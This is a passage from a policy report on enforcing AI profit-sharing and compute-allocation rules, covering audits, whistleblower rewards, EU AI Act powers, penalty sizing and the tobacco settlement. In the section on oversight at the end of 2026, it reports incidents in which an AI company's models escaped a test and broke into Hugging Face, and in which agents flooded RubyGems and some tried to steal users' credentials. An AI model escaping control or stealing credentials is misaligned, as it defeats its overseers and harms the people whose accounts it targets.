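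The OCC also planned to move resident examiners out of the banks. Keith Noreika, a former bank lawyer who ran the agency temporarily in 2017, paused the plan and rejected the argument that working on site leads to capture, according to Financial Advisor's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. A regulator could avoid some of this dispute by basing examiners in its own office near the company. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners based at least 50 miles from a bank added less to its rating, so working nearby has some value even when examiners are not on site.

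### Boeing and the limits of delegation

A regulator that can't hire enough experts may let the company's own staff do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with the Boeing 737 MAX. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in a unit that could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

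Boeing had given the aircraft new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. During development, engineers increased how far the software could move the tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

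The employees who checked Boeing's work for the FAA depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. A law Congress passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

Delegation to Boeing failed even though the company had strong reasons to prevent crashes. A company that understates its profit or hides chips has no such reason to report accurately. An AI regulator could still delegate routine work, such as scanning serial numbers, if it repeated some of that work itself. It should make its own judgement on anything that large sums depend on, such as the value of a model. FAA officials approved a design that Boeing then altered, so the regulator also needs a rule that reopens an approval when an important number changes.

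### How researchers caught Volkswagen

A company can also pass an honestly run test by behaving differently during it. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

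The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. In 2013 the engineers fitted portable equipment to the cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the standard, which made it hard to blame road conditions for the Volkswagens' emissions.

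The researchers published their results in 2014, and Californian and federal regulators began to investigate. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but new tests in California showed that emissions were still far too high. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the company's 2016 models, which finally led it to admit the truth in September 2015.

Outsiders can't inspect a data centre or read an AI company's internal contracts, so a regulator would have to give them data to check. For example, it could publish each data centre's yearly electricity use so that researchers could compare it with the number of chips declared there.

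The regulator's own checks should also be hard to prepare for. If inspectors always copied a site's records on the first Monday of the month, the operator could run forbidden work on other days. Continuous power readings from the electricity company would be much harder to prepare for.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Accountants already check large companies' profits, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the ordinary system, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so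 some auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system, and a random draw put the others into a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
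- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from picking more honest auditors.

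Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the fall. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of extreme readings, it was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

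The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants that were only slightly over the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an accurate report. Honest audits of AI companies would similarly change little if the regulator acted only on the largest breaches.

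The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. In 2015 Gujarat required random assignment of auditors across the state and had software choose them.

Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. Perhaps four accounting firms could audit a $1 trillion AI company. If two already sold it other services, the regulator would have to draw from the other two. A government could enlarge the pool by barring auditors from selling consulting to AI companies or by training a public audit team. Central payment is simpler, because the companies can pay the regulator, which then pays the auditors.

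The rate of back-checking should also depend on the money at stake. If each reading has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But an AI company could move $30 billion of profit with a single contract, and at the same rate there would be an 80 per cent chance that nobody rechecked it. The regulator should re-examine every very large contract and sample the rest.

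American listed companies already have part of this system. They still choose and pay their auditors, but an oversight board inspects a selection of the audits. In 2023 it found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46 per cent of those it reviewed. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common the problem is across all audits.

### Rewards for insiders

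An employee may know that a licence fee is a sham years before any auditor sees the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a law from 1863, someone with evidence that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf:

1. The insider files the case in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department.
2. The department investigates and decides whether to take over the case.
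3. If the case succeeds, the company pays up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.
4. The insider usually receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money if the government took over the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it did not.

In the year to September 2024, insiders filed 979 of these suits, and such cases produced more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion recovered under the act. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where the act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards work. Rewards also compensate employees for a real risk. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have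 lost the job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

The False Claims Act does not cover federal income or excise taxes, so an insider could not use it against a company that withheld shares due under the Sanders bill. It could apply if Congress made the payment a licence fee instead, because it covers companies that knowingly avoid a debt to the government. However, in September 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that suits by insiders under the Act are unconstitutional, contrary to earlier decisions by several appeal courts. The government appealed.

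The IRS pays insiders 15 to 30 per cent of what it collects using their information if more than $2 million is at stake. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who helped expose tax evasion through the Swiss bank UBS, received $104 million in 2012, after serving a prison sentence for his own part in it. An insider can't take the company to court if the IRS does nothing, and awards often take many years. A tax paid in shares would also need a rule for valuing the reward.

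These rewards have to be large enough to offset what employees of AI companies could lose by reporting. Suppose an employee would lose $10 million of shares by reporting a colleague's fraud. If the report led the IRS to collect $1 billion, the reward would be at least $150 million, so a one-in-ten chance of success would be worth at least $15 million. If the IRS collected only $50 million, the same chance would be worth $750,000 to $1.5 million. Rewards therefore work best for large frauds, while the reporting of smaller ones depends more on job protection and conscience.

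Companies can also use contracts to discourage staff from reporting problems. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would forbid retaliation against staff who report security weaknesses or violations of federal law connected with AI, and AI companies could not use contracts to remove this protection. Victims of retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill offers no reward for reporting and, like the Sanders bill, will lapse with the current Congress unless it passes first.

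California already protects some AI staff who report catastrophic risks, but not those who reveal that a profit figure is false. A US Senate bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports is closer to what an allocation rule would need. Only a few people may know about a hidden licence fee or a secret group of chips, so the company could guess who had reported it. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping reports narrow in scope and out of public view, which would also protect trade secrets.

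### Oversight of AI at the end of 2026

The European Commission has the broadest powers so far over companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against them. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it can demand documents, test models itself and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall a model, and it is building its own secure test environments. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

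The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked leading developers about safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, with advice from a panel of 60 scientific experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean a company has broken the law.

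Even this system depends partly on goodwill. Developers of the riskiest models must report "serious incidents", but the act's definition may leave out many cyberattacks. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI told the AI Office about the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and some tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what must be reported may partly explain the difference.

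California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves more to the developer. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, and the report needs only a short description. The law gives the state office that receives the report no power to demand a technical investigation. Large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require an audit. The governor has ordered officials to recommend changes, and LawAI proposes basing the reporting duty on events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls. A sharing rule could likewise require companies to report every transfer of model rights to an affiliate, whether or not they think it affects their profit.

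New York City has tried compulsory audits on a smaller scale. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly independent bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Outsiders could not check that decision.

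The remaining arrangements, including the White House agreement on outside auditors, are voluntary. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Evaluators inside a company could learn much more than visiting inspectors. But if they are there only by invitation, the company can remove them when they ask for something inconvenient.

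Nearly all of these powers and pledges concern safety, so officials could not use them to demand a licensing contract or a list of every chip a company controls. The closest overlap is in the EU, where developers must document how much computing power they used to train a model. These records could help check compliance with a cap on training runs, but they would not show how many chips the company holds or how it uses the rest of its computing power. The authority would need access to the whole group's accounts and contracts to enforce a sharing rule. To enforce an allocation rule, it would need records from suppliers, landlords and electricity companies, and a right to enter data centres without notice.

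## Penalties large enough to matter

Even a regulator that can see a company's contracts and count its chips has to make cheating unprofitable. Regulators usually do this with fines, but wealth-sharing rules could involve larger sums than existing fines were designed for.

### The fine for withholding $20 billion

Suppose a company owes $20 billion under a sharing rule and pays nothing. Evasion is profitable on average if D > p(D + F), where D is the debt, F is the fine on top of it, and p is the chance that the authorities catch the company and collect the money. If that chance is 50 per cent, the fine must reach $20 billion to remove the expected profit. If it is 25 per cent, the fine must reach $60 billion, because a quarter of $80 billion is $20 billion. If a company instead gains $20 billion from breaching an allocation rule and can't undo the breach, there are no arrears to collect,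 so the fine must reach $40 billion at a 50 per cent chance and $80 billion at 25 per cent.

EU technology laws cap fines at a percentage of worldwide turnover. Under the AI Act, the cap for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent, which the law firm Freshfields says applies to the whole group's turnover. The cap for prohibited AI practices is 7 per cent, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers", caps fines at 10 per cent, or 20 per cent for a repeat offence, according to the Council of the EU. The table applies these caps to a company with an annual turnover of $200 billion that withholds $20 billion.

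| Cap | Largest possible fine | Chance of detection needed to deter | Turnover at which the cap reaches $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models (3%) | $6 billion | 77% | $2 trillion |
| AI Act, prohibited practices (7%) | $14 billion | 59% | $857 billion |
| DMA, first offence (10%) | $20 billion | 50% | $600 billion |
| DMA, repeat offence (20%) | $40 billion | 33% | $300 billion |

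Legislators wrote these caps for other duties, and no authority could use them against a company that withheld AI profits. The AI Act's fines are for failures such as not documenting a model or giving the Commission misleading information. The DMA's fines apply to a list of duties that gatekeepers owe their users and business customers, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The caps are useful here only as a guide to how large a fine European legislators have allowed.

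Basing a fine on turnover makes sense when a breach is hard to value in money, as when a platform denies its users a choice. A sharing rule sets the sum owed, so the fine can be a multiple of the unpaid amount. A fine of three times that amount, charged on top of the amount itself, removes the expected gain from evasion if the chance of detection is at least 25 per cent, whether the company withheld $20 million or $20 billion.

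The DMA also allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, according to The Art of Service's *EU Digital Markets Act*. At that rate, the company in the table would pay about $27 million a day, or $10 billion a year. If it could earn 10 per cent a year on the $20 billion it withheld, the penalties would be five times what it gained by refusing to pay. Daily penalties therefore strongly discourage open refusal, but they have no effect on a breach that nobody has found.

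### Why the full fine may never arrive

Courts can reduce a fine. Under the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase one, and every fine must be proportionate, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1998 that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the offence. A $60 billion fine for a $20 billion debt is meant to make up for other breaches that the authorities never discovered, but a judge who compares the two amounts may find the fine excessive. Legislators could reduce this risk by writing the multiple into the statute and explaining the reason for it.

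Appeals also take years. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software. An EU court reduced the fine to about €4.1 billion, and Google lost its last appeal only in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*). In 2024, the General Court annulled a separate €1.49 billion fine on Google. The Commission appealed, and in November 2026 an adviser to the higher court criticised the annulment (UA.News, 2026, *EU court adviser criticizes annulment of Google’s €1.49bn fine*).

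A company gains by delaying payment unless it is charged interest. If it can earn 10 per cent a year, paying $40 billion in eight years costs it the equivalent of $18.7 billion today. If it withholds $20 billion and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, that delay raises the fine needed to cancel its expected gain, on top of repayment, from $20 billion to about $66 billion. Charging interest at the rate the company can earn would remove the benefit of delay.

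Limited liability sets another limit on penalties, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company worth $30 billion owes $20 billion and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost of evasion to its owners is at most a quarter of $30 billion, or $7.5 billion, however large the fine. John Coffee, an American law professor, called this problem the "deterrence trap" in 1981. A corporate group could create the problem deliberately by assigning the duty to a subsidiary with few assets, so the parent company should be liable too.

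A government may hold back from punishing a company it needs. In 2012 US prosecutors settled money-laundering charges against the bank HSBC for $1.9 billion instead of seeking a conviction. Congressional staff later reported that senior officials had feared a prosecution would harm the financial system. A government that relied on one AI company for defence software, or was counting on it to build data centres, would have similar reasons for caution.

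Foreign regulators also have to deal with the company's home government. In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join a court challenge by Elon Musk's platform X to a €120 million EU fine (Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*). The European Commission said it would defend the fine and did not expect the case to affect talks on American tariffs (ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026)). X had meanwhile moved to comply, and the Commission accepted its compliance plan in July.

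In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit that most US states brought over harm to children, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The settlement is close to the $20 billion fine in the example, but far below $60 billion.

### The Digital Markets Act fines on Apple and Meta

The Commission issued its first DMA fines on 23 April 2025 (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store, and Meta €200 million for not offering users a version of its service that used less of their personal data. The Commission had been due to issue the fines in March, but trade tensions with the United States reportedly delayed them (TRT World, *EU slaps Apple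 with $570M fine, Meta with $226M*).

Both fines were far below the cap. TechCentral.ie reports that a fine of 6 per cent of turnover could cost Meta more than €12 billion, so the 10 per cent cap would be more than €20 billion, about a hundred times what the Commission imposed. One reason may be that Meta's fine covered only the eight months from March to November 2024, according to Engadget's *Apple and Meta hit with first fines*.

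A month after the decision, the Commission threatened Apple with continuing penalties (PYMNTS's *EU Threatens Apple With Ongoing Fines For Non-Compliance With DMA* (2025)). Apple then relaxed its restrictions on links to outside offers but added new charges, including an "initial acquisition fee", according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026).

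In August 2026 Apple (2026) announced that it would drop those charges from 1 October. Under the new standard terms, a developer pays Apple 26 per cent of a sale made through Apple's payment system, or 15 per cent if the app sends the customer to a website to pay. The Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor how Apple applied them.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, says the new fees still break the law (Astera, *ЕС одобрил изменения App Store, Epic Games назвала новые сборы Apple «мусорными»*). The Commission had said in 2025 that developers should be able to tell customers about outside offers free of charge (Avcioglu, 2026, *Apple revamps EU App Store fees to resolve regulatory dispute*). That leaves open whether a 15 per cent commission on the resulting sale is a charge for the link. Apple's appeal against the €500 million fine was still pending in August (Infobae, 2026,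 *Apple reduce y simplifica las comisiones de App Store en Europa*).

Meta committed to letting EU users choose less personalised advertising from January 2026, the first such choice on its social networks (European Commission, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). Meta made changes under threat of continuing penalties, but the consumer group BEUC (2026) describes them as minor.

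The DMA has therefore changed what both companies do, although fines of this size can hardly have been the only reason. The threat of further payments probably mattered more, because the companies would have owed more for each month they resisted.

Apple's new fees show a risk that also applies to allocation rules. If a regulator ordered a data-centre operator to stop overcharging universities for reserved compute, the operator could lower its hourly price and add a connection fee. The order should therefore limit the total that a university pays per chip-hour. The Commission was more specific with Google in July 2026, setting out which Android features the company must open to rival AI assistants. Google has appealed, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), so precise orders can also be challenged in court.

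### Alternatives to a fine

A rule could require a company to keep a disputed sum in escrow while it appeals, as Apple did in Ireland. This discourages delay and makes collection much more likely. The 24 per cent chance of detection calculated earlier assumes that the authorities collect in only half of the cases they prove. At that chance, the fine must be about $63 billion to deter a company from withholding $20 billion. If escrow secured both the duty and the fine, the authorities would collect in every case they proved, so the chance would double and a fine of about $22 billion would be enough.

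Escrow fails when officials don't know how much to demand, since a company that hides its profit will deposit too little. The money must also be out of the company's reach. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee the cost of restoring their mines with little more than their own promise to pay. Three of those companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, with more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding.

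**Automatic transfer of shares.** Coffee proposed to avoid the deterrence trap with an "equity fine", which a company pays by issuing new shares. The company keeps its cash, so it has less reason to dismiss staff or cut services. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has 100 million shares and owes $40 billion in arrears and fines. It would issue 25 million new shares to the state, giving the state a fifth of the company. If the news then cut the company's value to $150 billion, the state's shares would be worth only $30 billion, so the rule should fix the sum owed and adjust the number of shares to match. The Sanders bill instead fixes a percentage. A share transfer also recovers little if the owners have already moved the technology to another business, and the state may have no power over a foreign company's share register.

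**Personal liability of executives.** Managers may fear prison more than their shareholders fear a fine. Since 2002, an American executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report has faced up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors must prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under that law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

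Fines on executives are easier to impose but may be too small. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. That sum would mean little to the founder of a $1 trillion company. A rule could require the chief executive to certify the company's profit or chip count each year. If the executive knowingly certified a false figure, the rule would cancel some of their shares and forbid the company to make up the loss.

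Suspending a licence can cost a company far more than a fine, but it also cuts off customers. Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017. Uber kept operating during its appeal, changed how it ran its London business, and won a 15-month licence from a court in 2018. The threat was useful even though no passenger lost the service. The threat of suspension might worry an AI company less if hospitals and government offices depended on its model, since it could expect them to lobby against a suspension.

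A freeze on growth is easier to use. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets after a scandal over fake accounts, and kept the limit until June 2025. Existing customers could still use the bank. A regulator could similarly forbid an AI company to add chips until it had paid what it owed. This would hurt a company most during a race to build better models, although one that had already bought enough chips could wait out the freeze.

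**Withdrawal of chips or public contracts.** A supply ban can be a powerful penalty. In April 2018, the United States barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and the government lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The ban won large concessions, but the government could not have kept it in place for long without destroying the company.

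Suspending a company from public contracts is a weaker threat if the government has no other supplier. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing staff had obtained documents belonging to a rival, Lockheed Martin. The Air Force could move some rocket launches to Lockheed Martin, but still made exceptions when it needed Boeing. Governments that want to use this sanction against an AI company should keep a second supplier under contract, even if that costs more.

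### Starting with mild measures

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators arrange their sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, with suspension and loss of the licence at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it complies.

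The argument for escalating penalties comes from the theory of repeated games. Both sides save money if the company complies after a conversation, but the company is tempted to cheat if it expects only talk. If it expects each refusal to bring a harsher response, complying early becomes its cheapest choice. The regulator then seldom needs to use severe sanctions, but the company must believe that it would. A regulator that can impose only a small fine or a complete shutdown will often be stuck with the small fine, so it also needs penalties in between.

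American pollution enforcement offers some support. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied the government's practice of imposing higher fines and closer scrutiny on plants that repeatedly broke air-pollution rules. Their simulation, based on plants' past behaviour, predicts that ending this escalation while keeping total fines the same would raise pollution damage by 164 per cent.

Other evidence suggests that mild measures do little by themselves. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut violations in the same state by about two-thirds over the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. But Makkai and Braithwaite (1991) surveyed the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes and found that the punishment they expected explained little of their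 compliance. The threat of penalties may therefore work better on factories that weigh costs than on organisations whose managers have other motives.

These studies cover hundreds of fairly small organisations, while an AI regulator might supervise five very large ones. Frequent contact with so few companies suits a gradual approach, but it also gives officials more reasons to avoid a confrontation. A company might need to cheat only once, for example by moving a valuable model to a foreign affiliate. If the regulator spent a year on each step, the model could be out of reach before the regulator got to its strongest penalties. Gradual escalation is best for late reports and minor counting errors, but if $20 billion is in dispute, the regulator should demand at once that the money be placed in escrow.

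### How to choose a penalty

A government can work through four steps before it writes a penalty into law:

1. **Estimate the gain.** Start with the unpaid duty and add what the company could earn by keeping the money. If it withholds $20 billion for three years at 10 per cent, the gain is about $26.6 billion by the end. For an allocation rule, estimate what the extra compute is worth, including any lead over rivals.

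2. **Estimate the chance of detection.** Count only breaches that would end in payment, and use a cautious figure. If the fine then exceeds what the company could pay, spend more on detection. Raising the chance from 25 to 50 per cent cuts the fine needed for a $20 billion duty by $40 billion, which would pay for a great many inspectors.

3. **Check whether the state would really use the sanction.** Ask who would have to approve it and what the government itself would lose. A suspension that would cost the company $100 billion, but that ministers would order in only one case out of ten, has an expected cost of $10 billion even if detection is certain. A $20 billion fine that the regulator always imposes is a better deterrent.

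4. **Protect third parties who rely on the service.** When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court appointed special administrators who kept supplying its roughly 1.6 million customers. A similar arrangement for an AI company would need access to its model weights, enough computing power to run them and money to pay its engineers. The government should set this up before any dispute begins, so that the company can't use its customers as a reason to avoid punishment.

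## Getting the money to the people it is owed to

Penalties can make a company pay, but they have no effect on what happens to the money afterwards. The government or fund that receives it can spend it on something else, and any breach would then be the recipient's rather than the company's. There may be no breach at all if the rule never said how the recipient must use the money.

### How the tobacco settlement collects money

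In 1998 the attorneys general of 46 US states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest American tobacco companies. The other four states had already settled separately. The states that signed gave up their claims for the cost of treating smoking-related illness, and in return the companies promised yearly payments for as long as they sell cigarettes in the country. More than 45 companies eventually joined, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement* by the National Association of Attorneys General, which helps the states enforce the agreement.

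The text in the California Attorney General's Office's *Master Settlement Agreement* has an independent auditor calculate each year's payment. In outline, it works like this:

1. The auditor starts with a base amount, which rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018.
2. It adds inflation, at a minimum of 3 per cent a year.
3. It reduces the total if the companies sell fewer cigarettes than in 1997. Each 1 per cent fall in sales cuts the payment by 0.98 per cent.
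4. It divides the bill among the companies by market share.
5. The companies pay into escrow, and the escrow agent passes the money to the states in fixed proportions.

If inflation had doubled the base amount to $18 billion and sales were 60 per cent below their 1997 level, the auditor would reduce that amount by 58.8 per cent and the companies would owe about $7.4 billion.

A state can ask its own court to order a company to comply, and can seek fines or criminal sanctions if the company disobeys the order. For seven years after the settlement became final in a state, officials there who had reasonable cause to believe a company had broken the agreement could also inspect its records and interview its directors on ten business days' notice. The companies paid $50 million into a fund for enforcement.

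Collection has worked under the tobacco settlement. The states and territories had received $176.4 billion by 21 April 2026, including about $6.3 billion in 2025, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026). But cigarettes are easy to count, and the companies signed because more than 40 states were suing them. AI companies face no comparable threat that they could end by sharing their profits.

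The tobacco settlement payments also work much like a tax on each packet, so the companies could pass the cost on to smokers. NAAG lists higher cigarette prices among the settlement's methods of reducing smoking. AI companies could similarly raise prices to cover a charge on each use of a model, while a levy on profit would be harder to pass on to customers.

### Two decades of disputes over outsiders

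Tobacco companies that stayed out of the settlement could sell cheaper cigarettes. The agreement therefore lets companies that joined pay less if they lose market share and a firm of economists finds that the settlement was a significant cause of the loss. This discount is called the non-participating manufacturer (NPM) adjustment.

Suppose the participating companies had 99 per cent of the market in 1997 and now have 92 per cent. The formula excludes the first two percentage points of the loss and triples the remaining five, so the companies can take 15 per cent off their payment. On a $7 billion bill, they save $1.05 billion.

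A state avoids this cut if it has a law that removes the outsiders' cost advantage and has "diligently enforced" it all year. The usual law makes outsiders put money into escrow for each cigarette they sell. The other states bear the exempt states' share of the cut. If the states that failed to enforce their laws were due a quarter of the $7 billion, the whole $1.05 billion cut would come out of their $1.75 billion, so they would lose 60 per cent instead of 15.

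With so much at stake, companies and states fought over what counted as diligent enforcement. Arbitrators took until 2013 to decide which states had enforced their laws in 2003, and ruled against six, including Missouri. Missouri's payment fell from $135 million in 2013 to $66 million in 2014, even including $24 million from a separate agreement.

Many states settled instead. Philip Morris USA (2013) took a $483 million credit against that year's payment after a deal covering 2003 to 2012. A deal with 19 states included releasing $4 billion to them, according to CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes*. New York's settlement released another $550 million from escrow after a decade-long dispute, CSP Daily News reports.

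More disputes and contracts followed, including the Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *2018-2022 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* (2020) and its *2023 and 2024 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement*. Washington State has settled with Philip Morris only for the years up to 2015 and will arbitrate later years, according to The Seattle Medium's *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris*.

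An AI sharing rule could avoid most of this by applying to every company by law. If it has to give companies a discount for competition from outsiders, the discount should depend on something an auditor can count, such as the deposits outsiders have made, rather than on whether a state has tried hard enough.

### What the states did with the money

The agreement's opening says it will provide "significant funding for the advancement of public health", but the agreement does not require states to spend their payments on health. NAAG describes the payments as money that states "may choose to use" for smoking prevention, and most states have used little of it that way.

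The table sets the payments in NAAG's record beside the states' prevention spending in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*.

| Year | Settlement payments | Prevention spending | Spending as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $7.02 billion | $750 million | 10.7% |
| 2012 | $6.15 billion | $457 million | 7.4% |
| 2025 | $6.26 billion | $765 million | 12.2% |

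The last column overstates how much settlement money went to prevention, because the spending figures include the four states with separate settlements and some money from tobacco taxes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* counts both settlement payments and tobacco taxes, and puts prevention spending at 3.4 per cent of the $21.7 billion that states will collect from them in the 2026 budget year. Only Maine spends as much on prevention as the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. The campaign wants states to spend more, but it publishes the figures for each state, so others can check them.

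Some states also spent future payments early. Washington sold 29.2 per cent of its payments from July 2003 onwards to the Tobacco Settlement Authority, which issued bonds to pay for them. This gave the state cash at once but left less for later years.

The settlement probably helped to reduce smoking despite the low spending on prevention. NAAG reports that the share of high-school students who smoked regularly fell from 36.4 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2019. Higher prices and limits on advertising probably contributed, as did policies outside the settlement. The settlement's failure was that money many people expected to pay for prevention went into general budgets, and the companies had no duty to stop it.

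States could have restricted by law how they spent the money. In Arkansas, a voter-approved law sets out which health programmes receive it, according to Claims Journal (2011). The settlement also kept some money out of state budgets, so legislatures could not use it to fill budget gaps. It scheduled $1.45 billion in payments between 1999 and 2003, before adjustments, for public education by a new foundation, now called Truth Initiative. Associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators chose six of the foundation's 11 directors, and those six chose the other five, most of whom were experts in health or child psychology.

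### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays most of its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and certain other mineral income. The constitution allows the fund's principal to be used only for investments that produce income, so politicians cannot spend it without another amendment, but the fund's income does not have the same protection.

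The first version of the dividend gave more to long-standing residents, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. The state then paid every eligible resident $1,000. A formula in state law set later dividends:

1. Take 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five budget years.
2. Transfer half of that to a dividend fund.
3. Divide the money by the number of eligible residents.

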